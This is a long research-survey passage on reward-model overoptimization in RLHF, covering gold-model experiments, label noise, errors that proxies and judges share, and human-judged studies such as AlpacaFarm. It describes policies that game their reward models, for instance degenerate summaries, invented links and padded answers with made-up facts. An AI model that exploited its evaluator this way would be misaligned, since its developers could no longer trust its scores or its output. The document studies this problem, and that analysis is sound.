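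It matters more which labels change. Bradley–Terry errors become rarer as the better answer's lead grows, while Coste and colleagues describe an error rate that stays the same whatever the lead. The table compares these two kinds of noise with a biased evaluator who follows the Bradley–Terry formula but first adds two points to the worse answer's score, perhaps because that answer sounds confident.

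| Better answer's lead in gold score | Wrong labels, flat noise | Wrong labels, Bradley–Terry | Wrong labels, Bradley–Terry with a two-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 48% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 38% | 82% |
| 1 | 25% | 27% | 73% |
| 2 | 25% | 12% | 50% |
| 4 | 25% | 2% | 12% |

With either kind of noise alone, the better answer is still preferred more often than not, so enough labels reveal the gold ranking. Bradley–Terry noise is especially mild because most of its errors fall on near-ties, where the wrong answer's gold score is only slightly lower. Even an average error rate of 33.6% matches the chance of a wrong label for a pair whose scores are only about 0.7 apart.

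With the bias in the last column, however, most labels favor the worse answer whenever the better one leads by less than two points, and further labels push the proxy further toward the wrong ranking. Errors at a similar overall rate can therefore be harmless or impossible to correct, depending on which pairs they affect.

In the theorem, each answer is compared with many others, so the noise averages out and the answer's share of wins approaches the right value. In the experiment, each answer appears in exactly one pair, so noise can average out only because the proxy learns features that many answers share, and errors on similar answers offset each other. If evaluators consistently overrate a feature, the errors don't cancel, and the proxy learns them.

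When Dai and colleagues reversed 15% of the labels in one experiment, every method's gold score fell, but their own method still scored highest. The noisy experiments omit shared bias, so they probably make extra human labels look more useful than they are.

### How learnable the evaluator is

A gold model is a single neural network that scores an answer from its text, and the proxy is a similar network that scores the same text. Human judgment may not work this way. An annotator may use information that isn't in the text, such as the result of running the code in an answer, a remembered news report or knowledge of the subject.

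Researchers usually represent this gap by making the gold model larger than the proxy. Coste and colleagues write that their gold model is much larger to reflect that human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. Wolf and colleagues also cite the difference in parameters to justify treating the gold model as a human labeler. A small proxy has difficulty copying a large gold model exactly, but this should get easier as the proxy grows.

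Ackermann and colleagues write that the human reward function is "generally not in our hypothesis class", meaning that no setting of the proxy's weights reproduces it. Even with unlimited labels, the proxy learns only the best available approximation for the initial policy's answers. Optimization changes the policy's answers, and a different approximation would be best for the new ones. More labels on the initial policy's answers cannot correct this mismatch.

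Suppose the quality of an explanation depends on its number of examples, x, as V = (8x − x²)/5. Quality rises until the fourth example and then falls. The initial policy uses between zero and three examples, and labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula. One example beats none 80% of the time, two beat one 73% of the time, and three beat two 65% of the time. A proxy that can represent a curve could extrapolate from these shrinking margins to a peak at four examples, even though no explanation in its data has that many. A proxy limited to straight lines would learn only that more examples are better. Even with unlimited labels, it would score eight examples above four, although V is zero for both eight examples and none.

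Ackermann and colleagues built a two-dimensional version with a bumpy true reward and a proxy with only four hidden units. The proxy was accurate near the starting policy but failed as the policy moved away. They then retrained the proxy on the same labels, giving more weight to samples the current policy was likely to produce. Repeating this let the policy get close to the best possible reward, because the proxy had enough capacity to fit the area around each successive policy, though not the whole surface at once.

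Small proxies cannot trivially copy a gold model. The proxies of Coste and colleagues agreed with held-out labels 60% to 75% of the time. The InstructGPT reward models predicted people's labels about as well, at 72%, even though noise in those labels limits how accurate any prediction can be. Still, the errors of proxies trained on gold labels shrink steadily with more parameters and data, while part of a person's judgment may remain impossible to learn however much of either a developer adds.

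If so, gold-model experiments overstate the long-run benefits of larger proxies and datasets. Under the law of Aouad and colleagues, the attainable gain keeps growing with log M if the KL budget is large enough, whereas for a human evaluator it might level off. The very small proxies in some experiments create a bias in the other direction. A proxy with 7 million parameters may be far easier to exploit than a reward model that a developer would use, so the absolute amount of overoptimization in those runs could be too high.

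### Errors that the gold model and the proxy share

Split each network's error into a part that both have in common, c, and a part of its own. The gold score is then V + c + g, and the proxy score is V + c + p, where V is true quality. Their difference is

P − G = p − g

Comparing the proxy's score with the gold model's score does not reveal errors that the two models share. Suppose both mistakenly add two points for a tidy bulleted layout. If optimization teaches the policy to use bullets and changes nothing else, both scores rise by two points and the experiment records an improvement.

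A proxy can come to share the gold model's errors in two ways. It can learn them from the gold model's labels, just as a proxy trained on human labels learns people's mistakes. It can also have them before this training, because both models were built from similar language models trained on similar text. This second source of shared error is mostly limited to gold-model experiments, since human evaluators are not built from a language model. It matters most on unfamiliar answers, where the labels give little guidance and two similar models may extrapolate in the same way. The gold model would then give a high score to an answer that a person might object to. As a result, the experiment would underestimate the gap between proxy scores and human judgments, and place the peak in answer quality too late in optimization.

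*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* proves that scores alone cannot reveal an error that all the judges share. Adding any amount that varies from answer to answer, such as two points for using bullets, to true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The scores therefore fit equally well with bulleted answers being better and with every judge overrating them.

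For a panel of J judges with independent common and private errors, the paper gives two formulas:

variance of the average error = Var(common) + Var(private)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(private)

If two judges' errors each have a common part and a private part, both with a variance of 1, disagreement is 0.5 and the average error has a variance of 1.5. Raising the common variance to 9 leaves disagreement at 0.5 but raises the variance of the average error to 9.5, all of which a search through many answers can exploit. Adding judges reduces only the private part, which limits the protection from an ensemble of proxies like that of Coste and colleagues. Their gold model may share the remaining errors, so an ensemble can look safer in a gold-model experiment than it would if people judged the answers.

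In one test of real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. That estimate is uncertain because a separate model measured quality. Independent noise in that model looks exactly like an error shared by the whole panel, so it would make the panel's models seem too similar. If the separate model made the same mistakes as the panel, the panel's models would seem more independent than they are.

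Broader comparisons have found that language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covered 349 models from one public leaderboard and 71 from another, and measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. If two models chose independently and evenly among three wrong options, they would agree a third of the time. Two related Llama models agreed 97% of the time, but agreement was also high between some models with no known connection, such as one from Google and one from the company Writer, which agreed 99.87% of the time. Agreement was higher between models with shared characteristics, and also between more accurate models. Replacing both the gold model and its proxy with better models may therefore increase the error that the experiment cannot detect.

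*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, reports a similar result. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Some of this agreement could come from wrong options that people would also find tempting, so exam questions can't settle whether language models share errors that people don't make.

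Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, address the question more directly because they measured errors against human ratings. They compared two "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three chatbot judges, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, on 5,003 judgments about essays, dialogues and other texts. Decision models choose among permitted answers and write no explanation. For seven sets of texts rated on graded scales, they took each decision model's 12 most confident errors and looked at what the chatbots had answered.

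For each decision model, 84 errors and three chatbots gave 252 verdicts. The chatbots repeated the Decider's wrong answer in 218 of them, or 86.5%, compared with 47.9% expected if the errors were independent. For Jev, they repeated the wrong answer in 96.0% of verdicts, compared with an expected 50.3%. These baselines are high because Rao and Callison-Burch calculated them from how often each chatbot gave that wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human rating. This accounts for judges that often agree because they are all too strict, rather than because they make the same specific mistake. More expensive chatbots from the same companies repeated 79.8% of the Decider's confident errors.

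If one of these chatbots had been the gold judge in a gold-model experiment with the Decider as the proxy, most of the Decider's confident errors would have counted as correct. At most 34 of the 252 verdicts would have revealed a disagreement. On a set of essays by language learners, however, the chatbots repeated the Decider's errors no more often than the baseline predicted. All 36 of their verdicts on these essays were still wrong, but 20 were even harsher than the Decider's.

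The study has two limits as evidence about overoptimization. First, the cause of the agreement is unclear. Shared training could produce it, and some of the Decider's training labels came from a close relative of the OpenAI judge. The human raters may also have followed conventions that were missing from the models' instructions, and many of Jev's confident errors were on items that the raters themselves disagreed on. Second, optimization favors answers that a judge overrates, but Jev and the chatbots scored below the human raters on average in six of the seven sets. Many of Jev's shared errors were therefore probably underratings, and best-of-n would avoid underrated answers. The Decider scored above the raters in three sets, so it erred in both directions.

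Detecting an error that similar models share requires evidence from outside that group. A program can check the final answer to an arithmetic problem, but open-ended questions have no such check, and a second model may be a poor substitute. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also compared two models from different families as measures of quality. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where answers that one model ranked higher tended to rank lower with the other. An experimenter who replaced one with the other as the gold model could reach a different conclusion about which answers had improved, and only human judgments could show which conclusion better matched people's views.

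## Overoptimization measured with human judges

OpenAI had already seen such a rise and fall with human judges two years before the gold-model experiment. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used PPO and comparisons from paid labelers to train language models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens.

### A curve drawn from human preferences

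To find out how far they could optimize against a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of theirs, which had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 47,000 comparisons. They varied the KL penalty so that some policies stayed close to the initial one and others moved far from it. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries that the original posters had written.

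The team set the reward model's average score for the reference summaries to zero, so its score for a new summary also predicts how often labelers would prefer that summary to an average reference.

Light optimization made labelers like the summaries more. With further optimization, the human win rate fell below the reward model's prediction, and eventually labelers liked the summaries less as the predicted score rose. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a shorter account of the project, adds that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the reference summaries. Quality therefore peaked near the top of the score range for human-written summaries, which fits the idea that reward models fail when they extrapolate.

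The heavily optimized summaries were plainly bad. The summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". The summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent were nearly the same, each with a complaint, three question marks, the phrase "negatively effecting" and a closing plea for help. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post.

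The labelers correctly judged these summaries to be worse, while the reward model scored them too highly. Labelers' preference for the policy's summaries therefore fell because the reward model had not fit their preferences accurately. If the policy had found a flaw that labelers also liked, their preference for its summaries would have kept rising. Measuring labelers' preferences can show that a policy is exploiting the reward model, but not that it is exploiting the labelers' own errors.

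The paper does not say how many policies are on the curve. It lists three that were trained against this reward model, at 3.8, 9.4 and 19 nats from the initial policy, and mentions a fourth at 250 nats. These are enough to show that human preference rises and then falls, but too few to estimate the gold-model coefficients α and β well, which would take several accurate measurements around the peak. The scales also differ, since labelers' preferences were reported as win rates and the gold model gave scores.

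Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries per post, which corresponds to 6.6 nats. They compared three reward models with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference. When they selected summaries by ROUGE, human preference peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models.

Stiennon and colleagues report that when best-of-n and PPO reached the same average reward, labelers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, although PPO had moved farther from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues later found much the same thing when they plotted gold scores against proxy scores. The human result is weaker evidence because Stiennon and colleagues do not show the data.

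### Best-of-64 in WebGPT

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons for *WebGPT*, OpenAI's web-search project. People preferred best-of-64 answers to single answers from the same model 68% of the time. The figure for reinforcement learning against the reward model was only 58%, and adding it to best-of-n brought little further benefit.

Best-of-64 corresponds to a divergence of only 3.2 nats. In the illustrative gold-model curve for best-of-n, the gold score peaked at 6.25 nats, so it would also still have been rising at 3.2. The WebGPT result therefore confirms the initial rise but doesn't test whether scores fall with further optimization.

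The same project includes a rare direct test of a reward model as a substitute for people. Nakano and colleagues trained a second, "validation" reward model on a separate set of human comparisons and used it to predict how often people would prefer best-of-n answers. Its predictions matched human preferences well up to n = 64. They expected it to overestimate this rate at larger n, because strong enough selection would exploit the validation model's errors too. They claimed accuracy only for policies that had not been trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model.

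So a model could replace the human judges when optimization was mild. Gold-model experiments also replace human judges with a model, but at much higher levels of optimization, where no one had checked the substitution this way.

### Splitting the human labels in two

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), at the AI company Anthropic, ran a similar check in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split their human comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimized a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with the other. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

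Early in training, the two scores agreed closely, but they later diverged, with the second reward model giving the lower score. Larger reward models were more robust, as in the gold-model experiments. Unlike a gold model, the second reward model had not produced the labels used to train the first, so its errors could not reach the first model through them.

In the earlier example, a confident answer deserves 5 points but gets 7 from people and 8 from the optimized reward model. If the optimized model's extra point comes from chance patterns in the first half of the labels, a reward model trained on the second half would reveal it by scoring the answer near 7, because that half has different chance patterns. The other two points of error remain hidden, because the annotators overrate confident answers in both halves and both reward models learn this preference.

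The check can also miss some fitting error, because the two reward models may share mistakes, as a gold model and its proxy can. Bai and colleagues call the experiments inconclusive for this reason.

They describe human comparisons of policies from different stages of training as the rigorous test, and they ran this test for their final models. Crowdworkers chatted with two models at once and chose the better reply at each turn. The policies improved over training, but by significantly less than the reward model had predicted.

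Overoptimization accounted for only part of that gap. During training, the policy added a single reply to a conversation that other models had written, but in the human test, the competing models wrote every reply. When the team scored the test conversations with the reward model, a significant part of the gap disappeared. Another possible cause is that score differences don't add up. If A leads B by two points and B leads C by two, people may prefer A to C less often than a four-point lead implies. A human curve below the prediction therefore overstates how much the policy has exploited the reward model, unless both scores come from the same conversations.

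Bai and colleagues also tested fresh labels with human judges. They trained two policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. The first policy's dataset covered only answers from an early model. The second's was an even mixture of those answers, answers that a reward model had selected, and answers from policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, which supports the gold-model finding that labels on optimized answers help. But the judges came from the same pool as the people who supplied the labels, so the test could not detect a preference the two groups shared.

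### How many comparisons a curve needs

Suppose one policy beats another with true probability p, and each comparison is independent. A conventional test should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of comparisons it needs is about

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

| True win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
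| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 58% | 300 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 68% | 58 |

With 2,500 comparisons, the test would detect a 52% win rate only about half the time. At five minutes each, 4,900 comparisons would take about 400 hours.

Small differences matter near the peak. In the illustrative best-of-n curve, the gold score falls from 1.25 at n = 1,000 to 1.16 at n = 60,000. If one point of gold score equals one point in the Bradley–Terry formula, people would prefer the best-of-1,000 answers over the best-of-60,000 answers about 52% of the time. Confirming that quality had fallen would take nearly 5,000 judgments, whereas about 60 would be enough to detect the 68% win rate in WebGPT.

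Measuring a whole curve takes more comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues compared each policy with the reference summaries instead of with the other policies, so the measured difference between two policies includes the sampling error of both win rates. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from a 50% one in this design takes about 9,800 comparisons per policy. A curve with ten policies would need about 98,000, more than the roughly 65,000 in the project's entire public dataset, which took labelers thousands of hours.

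Optimization can also make judging harder. Two labelers agreed 71% of the time on pairs of summaries from a supervised 6.7-billion-parameter model, but only 60% of the time on pairs from a model of the same size trained on human feedback. If one summary in every pair is better and labelers independently pick the worse one at a fixed rate, this drop doubles the number of comparisons needed. The 60% figure has a standard error of six percentage points, so the true factor could be much smaller or larger.

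Besides costing less, model judges can supply scores while training is under way, which people can't. Dai and colleagues chose GPT-4o partly for this reason. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a language-model judge with at least 500 prompts for measuring progress, and reserves human comparisons for the final choice of model. Under this advice, human judges evaluate only the end of the curve, after a model has judged the earlier points.

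Testing a proxy on held-out human labels is cheaper, but it measures the proxy's accuracy, not the quality of the policy optimized against it. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used gold models to compare the two in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*. They found only a weak relationship, and proxies with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

Recent papers sometimes add a small human check. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four language-model judges and a group of non-expert annotators made blind comparisons of a policy before and after reinforcement learning. The individual model judges preferred the trained policy in 56.7% to 62.0% of comparisons, while the human majority preferred it in 50.7%.

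The model judges seem to have overrated the effect of training, mostly because they called fewer ties than people did. The human majority preferred the original policy in 8.7% of comparisons and called about 41% ties, compared with 13.3% and 23.3% for the model majority. Without the ties, the trained policy won 85% of the time according to people and 83% according to the models. The paper treats this small test as a diagnostic check. The test covers only two points in training, so the policy could have been better at some stage in between.

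### Whether the human judges were right

Even a precise human win rate can reflect mistakes that the judges share. Stiennon and colleagues had seen this in an earlier OpenAI project, where labelers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. A curve based on those ratings would have shown the policy doing well.

For the 2020 project, the team trained the labelers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. In the main evaluations, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with one another. The team also repeated one comparison in most batches to see whether the labelers' standards were drifting, and the result stayed roughly constant. These checks make it unlikely that the labelers' judgments differed greatly from the researchers', though both groups could have made the same mistakes.

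Bai and colleagues instead let crowdworkers rely mostly on their own intuitions about what was helpful. They agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time. The crowdworkers knew they should reward honesty, but the researchers did not expect them to check many facts. The crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, so a policy that invented more links could have scored higher both with the reward model and in the human test.

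Nakano and colleagues required WebGPT to cite sources so that labelers could check its answers more easily, but labelers still found subtle fabrications hard to spot. The researchers also warned that their training gives a model an incentive to pick sources labelers will find convincing, even when those sources do not represent the evidence fairly.

Length is a harder case because longer summaries can be better. Labelers in the summarization project tended to prefer them, and the policies learned to write close to the maximum length. Adjusting for length reduced the larger policy's win rate against the reference summaries from 70% to 65%. The reward model exaggerated the preference for length. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people chose the edited version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher at most 66% of the time. Human scoring can expose that exaggeration,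 but it can't settle whether people also gave length too much weight. Whether the five-point difference counts as improvement or evaluator error depends on how much detail a summary should contain.

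## AlpacaFarm, where people and simulated annotators ran through the same pipeline

A gold-model curve and a human curve are hard to compare when they come from projects with different tasks, models and training methods. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) at Stanford produced both curves in one project. They had people and language models label answers to the same instructions, trained proxies on each set of labels, and optimized against the proxies with the same methods. It remains the closest comparison of human and simulated evaluators under optimization. The models are long out of date (the policy was Meta's LLaMA 7B and the strongest simulated annotator was an early GPT-4), but the design is still informative.

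The AlpacaFarm team wanted a cheap simulator in which researchers could try training methods before paying for human labels. They counted the simulator as a success if it ranked the methods in the same order as people did, even if the models it produced weren't good.

### Three sources of labels

The starting policy was LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. It generated two answers to each of another 10,000 instructions, and preferences between the two answers came from three sources.

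The first source was 16 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. (The paper's limitations section gives the number as 13.) Dubois and colleagues told the workers that a pair would usually take no more than a minute. To select them, they tested 34 candidates on 25 pairs that most of the student authors had judged the same way, and kept those who matched the authors more than 70% of the time. They also compared each worker's choices with GPT-4's and dropped one who agreed with it only about half the time. Both filters probably made the human labels more uniform than an unselected crowd's, and the second also made them slightly more like a language model's.

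The second source was a pool of 13 simulated annotators. Five were GPT-4, four were ChatGPT and four were Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, each with its own prompt. The prompts differed in format and examples, and two of the GPT-4 prompts included an instruction to prefer long or short answers. For training, the team also reversed 25% of the pool's labels at random. They replaced half of all the labels with random ones, which are wrong half the time, so they only had to pay for the other half.

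The third source was a single GPT-4 prompt with no reversed labels. It ran at temperature zero, which makes a model always give its most likely answer.

For each source of labels, the team built a proxy reward model from the starting policy, so the proxies had about 7 billion parameters. They optimized against each proxy with best-of-n, PPO and *expert iteration*, which fine-tunes the policy on answers selected by best-of-n. The final score was how often a judge preferred the policy's answers to Davinci003's on 805 instructions. People judged the policies trained on human labels, the pool without the reversals judged those trained on the pool's labels, and the GPT-4 prompt judged those trained on that prompt's labels.

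### Three curves

With people, the win rate rose along with the proxy score up to a point and then fell. It followed the same pattern with the noisy pool. With the single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate did not fall in the range tested, so a researcher relying on it would have concluded that optimization could safely continue for much longer. The GPT-4 simulation also made best-of-1,024 look much better than PPO, which contradicted the human results.

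The human curve is too noisy to show small differences between policies. A win rate from 805 comparisons has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so two policies must differ by about five points for the gap to be twice its standard error. It is also unclear how far the human win rate falls for best-of-n. One table gives a human win rate of 50.7% for best-of-1,024, and another gives 51% for best-of-16, which was about the best setting. Either the win rate barely changed between the two, or both entries describe the same run. The second explanation is plausible because the paper's list of answer lengths for human-trained policies stops at best-of-128.

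### Agreement and variability

Researchers usually test a simulated annotator by measuring how often it agrees with people. Dubois and colleagues compared each annotator with the majority vote of three people. A fourth person agreed with the majority 66% of the time, the simulated pool without reversals 65%, and the best single GPT-4 prompt 68%. By this measure, a model could replace a human annotator with no loss.

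The team also measured variance, which they defined as how often one label from a source differed from the majority of three other labels from the same source. A source that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5.

| Source | Agreement with human majority | Variance | Did the win rate fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 0.35 | yes |
| Pool with 25% of labels reversed | about 58% | 0.43 | yes |
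| Pool without reversals | 65% | 0.26 | no |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 65% to 68% | 0.10 | no |

Reversing a quarter of the labels lowers agreement from 65% to 0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25, or about 58%. Of the simulated sources, only the one that agreed least with people reproduced the shape of their curve.

A model can agree with people often and still be a poor stand-in for them in an experiment on overoptimization. Agreement measures how often two judges choose the same answer in ordinary pairs, while overoptimization depends on how well a proxy can learn a judge's choices. A consistent judge is easier to learn from than an erratic one, so two judges with the same agreement rate can yield proxies of very different quality.

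Variability is not a sufficient test either. The human figure of 0.35 is almost exactly halfway between the figures for the two versions of the pool, 0.26 and 0.43, so variance alone gives little reason to prefer one version to the other. Yet only the version with reversed labels showed a fall.

Neither measure shows how much the judges' preferences differ once random variation averages out. Dubois and colleagues tried to estimate this by comparing the majority of four simulated annotators with the majority of four people. They differed on 38% of pairs for the pool without reversals and on 33% for one of the best GPT-4 prompts. But four people are too few to establish what people in general prefer. If each person picks the more popular answer 73% of the time, which roughly matches the human variance, the majorities of two panels of four people would differ on about 30% of pairs, so much of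 the measured difference could be chance.

### Whether random noise explains the human fall

Dubois and colleagues suggest that the human curve fell partly because people's inconsistency made the proxy worse. They tested this in simulation by running best-of-n with and without reversed labels, for both the pool and the single GPT-4 prompt. Without reversed labels, the win rate kept rising in both cases. Reversed labels accounted for most of the overoptimization, which was strongest when they were combined with the pool.

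This is good evidence that random errors can cause a fall, because comparing the pool with and without reversals changes the training labels but keeps the final judge the same. The three main curves differ in both labels and judge, so they don't allow such a clean comparison. A policy trained on GPT-4's labels could learn something that only GPT-4 rates highly, and its win rate would keep rising with GPT-4 as the judge. The most useful missing curve would show how people judge a series of policies trained on GPT-4's labels.

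It is less clear that random errors caused the fall with human annotators. Dubois and colleagues tried reversing 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimization. The pool's curve therefore resembles the human one partly because the rate was tuned to produce overoptimization.

A rough calculation suggests that 25% is too high. Suppose every annotator in a source picks that source's more popular answer with the same probability, q, on every pair. A majority of three then picks it with probability m = q³ + 3q²(1 − q), and

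variance = 1 − [qm + (1 − q)(1 − m)]

For the pool without reversals, a variance of 0.26 implies that q is about 0.80. Reversing a quarter of the labels lowers q to 0.65, and the formula then gives a variance of 0.43, which matches the measured value. To reach the human variance of 0.35, the team would have needed to reverse only about 11% of the labels. Reversing 17.5% would already have raised the variance to about 0.39, above the human level, yet the team saw no overoptimization at that rate.

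If the simplification is sound and those runs used the pool's labels, random noise at the human level would not have been enough to make the simulated win rate fall. Something else would then have contributed to the fall seen with human annotators. The most likely candidates are systematic human errors.

Some models of human feedback leave out such patterns. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) represents a human score as the true reward plus random noise that averages zero, and an AI evaluator's score as the true reward plus a fixed bias, such as a preference for verbosity. The noisy pool similarly imitates people by adding random errors to a model's judgments. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, and reversing judgments at the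 same rate for every prompt ignores this.

A bias that varies between workers could explain the fall, but a bias they all share cannot, because they would also apply it when judging the final answers. For example, if one worker labeled many pairs and liked a formal tone, the proxy would learn to reward formality, and the other workers would mark the resulting answers down. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a procedure for deciding whether a language model can replace human annotators, includes such differences in one of its simulations by giving each annotator a personal tendency toward certain wrong labels.

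A shared preference could also cause a fall if the proxy extrapolated it too far. The straight-line proxy described earlier did this when it kept rewarding extra examples after they had stopped helping.

The human and simulated win-rate curves had the same shape, but the lengths of the answers suggest that the win rates fell for different reasons. The starting policy's answers averaged 278 characters. With human labels, the average for PPO's answers shrank from 683 characters after 40 steps to 624 after 80 and 496 after 200. With the noisy pool, it grew from 638 characters after 20 steps to 863 after 80.

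Part of this difference may come from the training settings. The KL penalty coefficient was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, which could have let the simulated policy move further. But the two coefficients aren't directly comparable, because the proxies' scores were on different scales. The reported lengths for the simulated policy also stop at 80 steps. The different settings are still a reason not to infer a common cause from two similar-looking curves.

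Standard tests of a reward model may miss damage from noisy labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), randomly flipping labels had little effect on a reward model's accuracy until the noise reached a certain level, although the model became less confident in its predictions.

### Matching ranks, different gains

Dubois and colleagues' main result is that simulated and human win rates ranked the systems in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean identical rankings). The figure covers ten systems, including GPT-4, ChatGPT and the original LLaMA, which differ so much that almost any sensible judge would rank them similarly. Among only the models the team trained, the correlation is 0.94.

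Two of the remaining six policies learned only from demonstrations, without preference labels. The other four used PPO, best-of-n, expert iteration and *binary FeedME*, which fine-tunes the policy on the preferred answer in each pair. People and the simulator ranked these four identically. Random rankings would match one time in 24, so this is encouraging but limited evidence.

The correlation is also little evidence about overoptimization. The ranking compared methods at settings chosen to work well, and the team searched for good settings for training on human labels within ranges they had found in simulation. A simulator could rank tuned methods correctly and still mispredict how much further each could be optimized before its results got worse.

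A more demanding test is to train a policy on simulated labels and let people judge the result.

| Policy | Training labels | Human win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | people | 55% |
| Best-of-16 | people | 51% |
| PPO | single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| Starting policy | none | 44% |
| PPO | noisy pool | 43% |

PPO did 12 points worse with labels from the noisy pool than with human labels, a gap of nearly five standard errors, so the pool was not a faithful substitute for human annotators. People liked the policy trained on the pool's labels no better than the starting policy, while simulated evaluation showed a large improvement, from 36.7% to 46.8%. The simulator therefore ranked PPO correctly as a method but was wrong about whether this particular policy had improved.

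Dubois and colleagues see a tradeoff in which a simulator that imitates people more faithfully trains a worse model. The clean GPT-4 labels produced the better policy of the two simulations. But the human labels, which were also noisy, produced the best policy of all, so human-like noise does not by itself prevent improvement. The pool's labels were noisier than people's and may also have rewarded different things, and the test can't separate these two explanations for the pool's worse policy.

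### A preference for longer answers

Dubois and colleagues also checked whether the simulated annotators shared people's preferences for longer answers and for lists. People chose the longer answer in 62% of pairs, and the simulated annotators did so in 64%. For answers containing lists, the figures were 69% and 63%. The team concluded that policies trained in the simulator would probably behave much like those trained on human labels.

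Similar averages are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the two groups may prefer the longer answer in different pairs. If one group prefers it in 62% of pairs and the other in 64%, they could agree on as few as 26% of pairs. One group might reward useful detail and the other padding, and a policy would then learn different behavior from each.

A preference for length isn't always an error, as with the summaries discussed earlier. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that some users explicitly ask for longer, more detailed answers. To tell a preference for detail from a preference for padding, researchers have to vary the two separately.

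In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) attempted this by using GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that one feature became stronger, for example by lengthening a concise answer with redundant phrases. GPT-4o then rewrote the result back toward the original, so that both versions in each comparison were its rewrites. For each feature, three people compared the two versions of 100 answers. Four reward models and three chatbots acting as judges evaluated the same pairs.

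Across all five features studied, the models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They chose the padded version about 60% of the time, which is close to the overall preference for length in AlpacaFarm. Yet length was one of the two features on which the chatbot judges differed most from people. For lists, the reward models conflicted with people in only about 15% of cases. A model can therefore be a good substitute for people on one feature and a poor one on another, and a similar overall rate does not show on which features it is a good substitute.

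The match could also fail to hold for newer models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on school mathematics answers, varying their length while keeping the solutions correct. An older reward model favored wordy answers, but some state-of-the-art ones had overcorrected and gave them lower scores. *AlpacaFarm*'s figures of 62% and 64% therefore can't be applied to a current gold model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several other studies in which people and language models responded to length differently.

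Longer answers also give a policy more room to invent details. When asked who made Berlin, the starting policy said only that the German people had. The policy trained on human labels wrote a paragraph of history describing Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, as Berlin's mayor. The policy trained on simulated labels wrote even more, including an account of two tribes arriving around 2300 BC. Dubois and colleagues say it is unclear whether any of their trained policies became more accurate. The rise in the human win rate from 44% to 55% therefore reflects approval rather than accuracy, and workers who spend less than a minute on a pair may not notice such mistakes.

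### Why clean labels led to overoptimization in 2022

The ablation seems to conflict with the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, in which the gold score fell even though the labels had no noise. That result shows that overoptimization doesn't require random errors. Three differences between the experiments might explain the apparent conflict.

Gao and colleagues used proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, whereas those in AlpacaFarm had about 7 billion. Larger proxies delay the peak, so this difference could explain why clean GPT-4 labels produced no visible fall.

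AlpacaFarm trained its proxies on 10,000 comparisons, while Gao and colleagues trained theirs on 90,000. Less data should cause more overoptimization, so this difference makes it harder to explain why there was no fall in AlpacaFarm.

**Range of optimization.** Best-of-1,024 is 5.9 nats from the initial policy, while best-of-60,000 is 10. On the illustrative best-of-n curve used earlier, the gold score peaks at 6.25 nats, so an experiment that stopped at 5.9 would show only the rise. The limited range is a weaker explanation for PPO, which can move much further than 5.9 nats.

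The two experiments also differed in precision. On the same illustrative curve, answers from the peak would beat best-of-60,000 answers about 52% of the time. With 805 comparisons per policy, AlpacaFarm would probably have missed a fall of that size. The flat or rising GPT-4 curve therefore rules out a large fall within the tested range, but not a small one or one beyond that range.

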